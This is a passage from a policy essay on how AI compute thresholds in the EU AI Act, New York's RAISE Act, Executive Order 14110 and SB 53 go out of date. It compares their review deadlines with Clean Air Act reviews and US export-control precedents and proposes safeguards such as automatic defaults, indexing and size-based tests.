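The old threshold matters more now than it did in 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company can face those fines because its model passed a threshold that many governments and experts consider outdated.

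The Act reduces the effect of a late update. The Commission can place a model below the 10^25 threshold in the systemic-risk category if it is capable enough, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong there. EPA has no comparable way to correct an outdated air limit one place at a time. But deciding model by model takes work, so it becomes a poorer substitute for a new threshold as the number of models grows.

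### Suing the Commission for failing to act

The EU's version of a deadline suit is the action for failure to act, under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The plaintiff first formally calls on the Commission to act. If the Commission hasn't stated its position within two months, the plaintiff has another two months to go to court. If the plaintiff wins, the court declares that the Commission broke the law. The Commission must then comply, but the court doesn't set a schedule, whereas an American judge would.

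National governments and EU institutions can bring this action without showing that the delay harmed them. A company or charity generally has to show that the missing act would have concerned it directly, which is much harder. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, "any person" can sue.

Sweden won such a case in December 2015. An EU law on pesticides and disinfectants had required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 13, 2013, setting scientific criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the date and said it had to finish an impact assessment first. In *Sweden v Commission*, the EU's General Court rejected this excuse because the duty was clear and had a fixed date. The Commission still didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017, 21 months after losing and almost four years late.

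Sweden's case depended on that date. Someone suing over the AI threshold would have to show that an update had become "necessary", and EU judges usually leave such technical assessments to the Commission. The Commission could also end the case by replying that it considers 10^25 appropriate for now. Because it would then have stated its position, the plaintiff would have to challenge that decision on its merits in a different kind of suit. EPA had a similar option in the sulfur oxides suit.

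The governments with the clearest right to sue seem to be the ones that want looser rules. France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold in 2025, and either could bring a case, but they are unlikely to because it is easier to press the Commission in private. A safety group that wanted a lower threshold would struggle to bring a case itself, so it would need to persuade a sympathetic government or the European Parliament to sue.

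### The dates the EU has missed so far

The Commission and the bodies it relies on have already missed several AI Act dates. The code of practice for general-purpose models was due by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published it on July 10, ten weeks late. It published guidance for developers of systemic-risk models on July 18, about two weeks before those developers' duties began. The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on which AI systems count as high-risk.

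The longest delays concern technical standards, which explain how to comply with the rules for high-risk systems such as AI used in hiring. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated that month. The Commission hadn't yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

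These delays are weak evidence that the Commission would be slow to update the threshold. Writing dozens of pages of technical requirements with industry and national bodies is much harder than changing one number. The Commission also depends on CEN and CENELEC for standards, but can draft a new threshold itself. The missed guidelines are a closer comparison, because the Commission had to write them itself by a fixed date.

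More important for anyone designing a deadline, Parliament and the Council responded to the late standards by postponing companies' duties. The Omnibus moved the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The reasons given in the Omnibus were the missing standards and the late creation of national authorities.

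There was a fair case for this, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing exactly how. But the public lost protection because officials and standards bodies were late. When EPA misses an air quality review, the old limit at least stays in force. The rules for general-purpose models have so far been closer to the American pattern. They became enforceable on schedule in August 2026, with the old threshold and without the standards.

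### New York: rules "as needed"

Governor Kathy Hochul approved New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

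Before those amendments, the law firm Jones Walker described the threshold as more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The law would also cover smaller models that a developer trained on the output of such a model. The final version aligned some key definitions with California's.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the program. The office can adopt rules as needed to carry out the Act, according to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance industry publisher IRMI. A general power like this doesn't normally let an agency change a number written into a statute. The office could probably explain how developers should count operations, but the Legislature would most likely have to pass another law to change the 10^26 threshold.

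The department will also publish a yearly AI safety report, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and could use it to advise on the threshold. New York courts can order officials to perform a clear legal duty, but a power to make rules "as needed" creates no duty for a judge to enforce. As in California, the Act's penalties apply to developers.

Aligning New York's law with California's could also slow updates in both states. If California changed its threshold, New York would have to follow or give up the alignment it had just negotiated. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so three legislatures would now have to coordinate to keep their laws aligned.

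### The federal threshold that stayed interim

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, required the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government on how they trained, tested and protected their most powerful models. The department also had to define which models this covered and update the definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until the department set a definition, the reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

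The order set no date for replacing these interim figures. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule for regular reporting, which kept 10^26 as the general threshold for models. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The interim threshold was therefore in place for the entire time the order was in force, almost 15 months. Nobody could have sued to speed up its replacement, because the order, like most executive orders, stated that it created no enforceable rights.

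Fifteen months is short for US rulemaking. EPA's quickest recent review took 30 months, so it would be unfair to say the Commerce Department neglected the job. The department may also have thought 10^26 was still about right, since it chose the same figure for its proposed rule. But the interim number removed any urgency, because the reporting duty worked without a permanent definition.

The order is no longer in force, but SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", the same number and phrase that the order used as a stopgap in 2023.

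## How should an AI threshold law guard against late reviews?

An AI threshold law should specify what happens if officials miss a review date. Otherwise the old threshold stays in force, and a compute threshold can be badly out of date within two years. The most promising safeguard is a default consequence, a rule that takes effect automatically if the date passes without a review. It would work better with a short review cycle, independent advice and a second test based on the developer's size. All of these safeguards have weaknesses, and most have already worked poorly elsewhere.

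### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year.

They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They modeled capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. This gave a value of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

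At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* operations after *t* years. The table also shows a slower rate, from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and a faster one, which Ho and colleagues found when they looked only at the models with the best training methods at each date. The last row uses the 4.3-year average delay that Yeatman found for Clean Air Act deadlines.

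| Time since the threshold was right | Compute needed, falling 3x a year | Falling 6x a year | Falling 9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 4.3 years | 8.9 × 10^23 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 7.9 × 10^21 |

If officials were as late to update an AI threshold as EPA has been to review its air quality standards, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model with about 1/2,200 of the compute before the threshold changed.

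These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The rate itself.** Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because the three LLaMA families gave different values of *k*.
- **A constant rate over time.** Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Some of that may have come from extra compute, but better training methods could also be arriving faster.
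- **The same rate at every scale.** Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out. If so, the compute needed may fall more slowly than the table suggests once it gets far below 10^26, so the last row is the least reliable.
- **No distillation.** Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model. A developer that can copy from a stronger model may need even less compute of its own.

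The 10^26 figure dates from October 2023, so it is more than three years old. Over three years, a sixfold improvement each year compounds to a factor of 216, and even the slower estimate of threefold a year gives a factor of 27.

There is now direct evidence that a threshold of 10^26 operations is too high to capture the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that total includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. SB 53 also counts later training, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would seem to fall outside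 its definition of a frontier model. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded on the same day that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic had called that number a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25.

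David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has the opposite worry. He argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both sides could be right about the facts, because some leading models may use 10^27 operations while others perform nearly as well with less than 10^26. If so, no single compute threshold separates frontier models from the rest.

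Hardware also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in hardware for a given price at about 1.3 times a year. The threshold can therefore become too high for the most efficient developers and too low for the rest.

### A compute limit that kept rising

The closest precedent for a legal compute threshold is the US limit on computer exports. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). MTOPS is a rate, whereas training compute is a total, but advances in technology quickly make both kinds of threshold outdated.

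GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions to the limit since 1993, or about one every 14 months. Together they raised it nearly a thousandfold in eight years, an average rise of roughly 2.4 times a year. The limit rose faster toward the end. It was 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, according to GAO, and the President announced a rise to 190,000 in January 2002.

Congress tried to slow this down. A defense law for fiscal year 1998 required the President to send Congress a report justifying each change. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold computers that fast, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect on national security. Exporters also had to notify the government of planned sales of computers above a certain speed, and Congress imposed a waiting period, at first 180 days and later 60, before a change to that speed could take effect. Under the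 U.S. Code, any time after Congress has adjourned for good doesn't count toward the 60 days. The license limit could change faster, and the rise to 28,000 took effect immediately.

GAO had to check the President's reports, and it repeatedly found them inadequate. The report behind the 2002 increase predicted that computers running at 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers listed in the report and found only one making such a machine. Officials had relied on what the industry told them, and the change had begun with a letter from an industry coalition. The report contained little on military uses, and GAO also found its treatment of national security inadequate.

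The problem began before 2002 and continued afterwards. The government relaxed the limit in 1996 based on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence for its main conclusion, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998). GAO told Congress in *Export Controls* (2000) that the executive branch hadn't clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. The justification GAO examined in 2006 also didn't meet the law's requirements.

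The unit of measurement, MTOPS, went out of date too. Officials and companies told GAO that it no longer reflected what computers could do. The State Department argued that buyers could get around the limit by linking smaller machines, though a Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines were less capable than a single fast one. By 2006 the government had switched to Weighted TeraFlops, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

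So an agency doesn't have to be slow to update a technical threshold. Presidents acted quickly because they could change the limit alone and because a well-organized industry wanted it raised. The same pressure could lead regulators to raise AI thresholds promptly but lower them late, since most developers would rather stay outside the rules. Congress's reporting rules didn't counter this pressure, because a President could raise the limit even after submitting a weak report.

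### What should happen when the date passes?

The Clean Air Act sets a default consequence for missed deadlines on toxic air pollutants, though not on the six national standards. EPA's *Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1994) explains that if EPA is 18 months late with an industry's emission standard, major polluters in that industry have to apply for individual permits. The permitting authority, usually a state, then sets a limit for each plant that should match what EPA's standard would have required. Lawyers call provisions like this "hammers".

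The hammer prevents polluters from escaping control just because EPA is late. It also gives most companies a reason to want EPA to finish, because they would rather have one predictable national rule than negotiate plant by plant. The air quality standards lack any such incentive.

The hammer's record is less impressive. EPA still finished the standards for large sources about four years late, according to GAO. EPA might have taken even longer without the hammer, but there is no good comparison. Morales, writing in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review* after a court struck down EPA's mercury rule for power plants, called the hammers "relatively untested".

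A legislature could write a similar rule for AI in two ways. The simpler one is to lower the threshold automatically if the agency is late. For example, a law could require an agency to confirm or change a 10^26 threshold by January 1 each year, and lower it to 10^25 if the agency did neither. The other is to decide case by case, as under the Clean Air Act. If the agency was late, developers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would have to submit test results, and the agency would decide which models to cover until it set a new threshold.

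I expect the first version to work better when a shortage of staff causes the delay, because it requires no extra decisions from an agency that is already behind.

 

Case-by-case decisions are more accurate, but they give a stretched agency more to do.

A default can also fail if officials like its result. An agency that wanted a lower threshold but didn't want to defend one could miss the deadline and let the default lower it. Requiring the agency to publish a reasoned decision within a few months of the default would reduce that temptation. Legislators can cancel the default when it is about to take effect. The EU postponed companies' duties for high-risk AI when the technical standards were late, which shows how easily lawmakers give way when a deadline would hurt companies that aren't to blame for the delay.

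An expiry date also sets a default, and it would be safer to put one on an exemption than on the threshold itself. If the threshold expires, nobody has any duties until officials replace it, so developers would gain from blocking a renewal. US export controls faced this problem when the law behind them, the Export Administration Act, lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001. Presidents kept the controls going with emergency powers, so the expiry dates created legal uncertainty without producing a new law. For example, an AI law could exempt models between 10^25 and 10^26 for 18 months at a time, and the exemption would end unless the agency renewed it and gave its reasons.

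### Could the threshold update itself?

Automatic indexing would avoid late reviews. Federal income tax brackets have risen automatically with inflation since 1985. This works because the government publishes a trusted price index every month. A law could similarly divide an AI threshold by six each year.

But algorithmic efficiency has no official index, and errors in the assumed rate compound each year. A formula that assumes efficiency grows sixfold a year would divide the threshold by 1,296 after four years. If the true rate were threefold, the threshold should have been divided by only 81, so it would be 16 times too low. If the true rate were ninefold, it would be about five times too high.

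Legislators who index the threshold must also decide what it is for. The threshold should fall if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but it might need to rise if the aim is to cover only the leading models. A formula can serve only one of these aims, so it is more useful as the default when a review is missed than as a replacement for reviews.

Lawmakers could instead tie reviews to events or test results. Anthropic's safety policy has such a trigger, which applies when AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution could plausibly explain the difference. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at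 METR, which evaluates AI systems and had just investigated Anthropic's rate of progress. If a trigger depends on judgment, people will argue about whether it has occurred instead of when to hold a review, and a company shouldn't be the one to decide.

A purely statistical trigger has problems too. Ho and colleagues tested whether they could use their capability scale to detect a doubling in the speed of progress. In simulations, detection usually took two or three months, which is fast enough to be useful. But when they simulated steady progress, the method indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, they found that progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. A law that required a doubling would have missed this, although the difference between 1.95 and 2 means very little.

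These errors matter less if the trigger only starts a review. A false alarm then takes up some staff time but doesn't give anyone new legal duties. The trigger could also be something outsiders can check, such as a serious incident involving a model below the threshold. McCandlish said the rules had failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied only on the compute threshold. An event like that is a good reason to review the threshold within weeks.

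Quick partial revisions would also help, because the agency could change one number without reopening the whole law. EPA's experience suggests that the law should require the agency to consider making such revisions and set a short timetable for drafting and public comments, which took EPA longer than the science. A right to petition for a revision would help if the agency had to grant or refuse each petition, with reasons, within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days. A court could then review a refusal.

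### Advice, money and someone to sue

Independent advisers can make it obvious that a threshold is out of date, even though they can't change it. To do that, they need to publish on their own schedule, whether or not the agency is ready. CASAC has its own deadline, but it mostly responds to EPA's drafts, so when EPA is late, the committee has little to publish. EPA can also dismiss the whole committee, as it did in 2025.

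An AI panel would be harder to silence if several institutions appointed its members for staggered terms. It should also do its own analysis instead of waiting for a government draft. Independent analysis is realistic because the panel would advise on one or two numbers, whereas an air quality review covers thousands of studies.

GAO's work on computer exports shows that advice can be ignored. GAO was independent of the President, the law required it to check the justifications for changing the export limit, and it published blunt criticism for years, but the limit kept rising. In 2002 it suggested that Congress consider requiring full compliance with the law before any further change, because the departments had ignored its earlier recommendations. Advice on an AI threshold would have more effect if the responsible agency had to respond in writing by a fixed date, and if the advisers' number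 became the default when the agency failed to respond. This would give unelected experts some power over which companies have legal duties, so a legislature might want to restrict how far they could move the number.

Dedicated funding would make it harder for an agency to blame late reviews on a lack of staff. Since 1992, US drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of their products, and the Food and Drug Administration agreed to target dates in return. The staff needed to reconsider an AI threshold would cost little compared with the revenue of the companies above it. The usual objection is that an agency may become too eager to please the companies that pay it, but a legislature could set the fee so that it didn't depend on the outcome.

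Money won't help if the agency has the staff but gives them other work, as EPA seems to have done at times. A fund that the agency could spend only on threshold reviews would solve part of that problem.

Finally, a law could require a specific official to sue the agency if a review is more than, say, 60 days late. Both the Clean Air Act and EU law let outsiders sue over late reviews, but the most likely plaintiffs often have reasons not to sue.

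The law should require the official to sue, because an official with a choice may have good reasons to avoid a fight with the government. In 1974 Congress gave the head of GAO the power to sue if a President withheld money that Congress had approved for spending, and in the first 50 years GAO used it once. Even a compulsory suit takes time. The court in the PM2.5 designation case took three months to issue an order, which is quick, and then gave EPA almost seven more months. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall by more than three-quarters in those ten months. Lawsuits are therefore better as a backup to an automatic default than as the main way to enforce an AI deadline.

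### Regulating developers as well as models

A threshold goes out of date more slowly if it doesn't depend on compute alone. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $500 million threshold would rise with inflation.

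Under this approach, a company's size mainly determines whether the law covers it, and the compute figure only excludes large companies that don't build advanced models. Accountants already measure revenue and spending, and neither number becomes obsolete when someone invents a better training method. Legislators could also set the compute figure low without affecting many small firms.

The size test answers much of Sacks's objection, at least to the published framework. A startup could train a model well above 10^25 and still have no duties until it became very large. Sacks was also criticizing a draft bill based on Anthropic's ideas, which he said would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That could happen if the bill left out the size test, or if AI revenue grew so fast that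 $500 million became ordinary. Because revenue could grow that way, a revenue threshold also needs reviewing, though less often than a compute threshold.

The more serious weakness is that a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and never be covered, because a developer has to meet both conditions. This becomes more likely as training becomes more efficient. By the sixfold estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take less than 3 × 10^24 in two years, which is within reach of many more companies. A size test is a good way to decide who should publish a risk plan, but it can't be the only test if the law is meant to catch every dangerous model.

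The framework also says that capability thresholds may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. A capability test would fit the law's purpose best. But developers and regulators can only apply it fully once a model exists, whereas developers can estimate compute before training starts. Test results also depend on how the tester runs the model. One compromise is to use compute to decide who must run the tests, and the results to decide who has the heavier duties. The compute threshold can then be low, because a developer wrongly covered by it would only have to run the tests.

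Anthropic has a stake in these rules. McCandlish said the lower threshold could affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals. But, as Sacks argues, a large company can also afford compliance more easily than a smaller competitor.

The framework has the same gap as existing laws. It recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year but proposes no consequence for a late review.

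### Where the comparison with air quality breaks down

An air quality standard limits how much pollution people breathe, whereas an AI threshold usually decides only which developers have to do something, such as publish a report or test a model. Strict duties can do a lot of good even if the threshold is slightly outdated, and updating the threshold doesn't fix useless duties. Reviewing the threshold on time therefore matters less to good AI regulation than reviewing the PM2.5 limit on time does to good air regulation.

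An old air limit still protects everyone as much as it always did, even if new evidence shows that they need more protection. An old AI threshold, however, can lose its effect completely if the most capable models all drop below it. It can also cover dozens of ordinary models, which wastes regulators' time and developers' money. An AI review has to look for both errors, so a deadline that always lowered the threshold would be a mistake in the long run.

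The biggest difference between air quality standards and AI thresholds is how quickly they go out of date. In the PM2.5 case, new research lowered the key study average from 9.9 to 9.3 micrograms per cubic meter in about three years, a change of 6%. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for AI is a change of more than 80% in one year. EPA can be two years late and still have a limit close to the right one, but an AI agency that was two years late could have a threshold that was wrong by a factor of 36. A five-year review cycle is therefore far too long for a compute threshold, and even a yearly one may be too slow.

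An AI threshold should be much easier to review than an air quality standard. It doesn't need a 14-chapter science assessment, and a small mistake does less harm. A company that SB 53 covers by accident has to publish a short report, whereas a new air limit can force a factory to redesign its smokestacks. Officials can therefore act on weaker evidence and correct the number the following year. A thorough review might do more harm than good if the threshold went out of date before the review was finished.

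EPA reviews published research, but AI officials have a harder job because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. Until Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026, outsiders generally overestimated how much compute its models used. A regulator that hears only from developers above the threshold can't tell how capable the models below it have become. The law should therefore require large developers to report the training compute and test results of their strongest models, even if they fall below the threshold.

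Some lessons from air quality apply however fast the science moves. The law should set a deadline for a decision on the threshold, because an agency can finish a report on time and change nothing. It shouldn't rely on outside groups to sue to enforce that deadline. The agency also needs to start early. On a yearly cycle, an AI agency would have to begin collecting evidence for the next decision almost as soon as it published the last.

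Legislators can also allow for some delay when they choose the first number. If they expect a threshold to last two years, they could set it at the level that will be right a year after the law passes. If the right threshold falls sixfold a year, a legislature that wanted to cover models as capable as today's 10^26-operation models would write 1.7 × 10^25 into the law. The threshold would be too low in the first year and too high in the second, but never by more than a factor of six unless the review was late.
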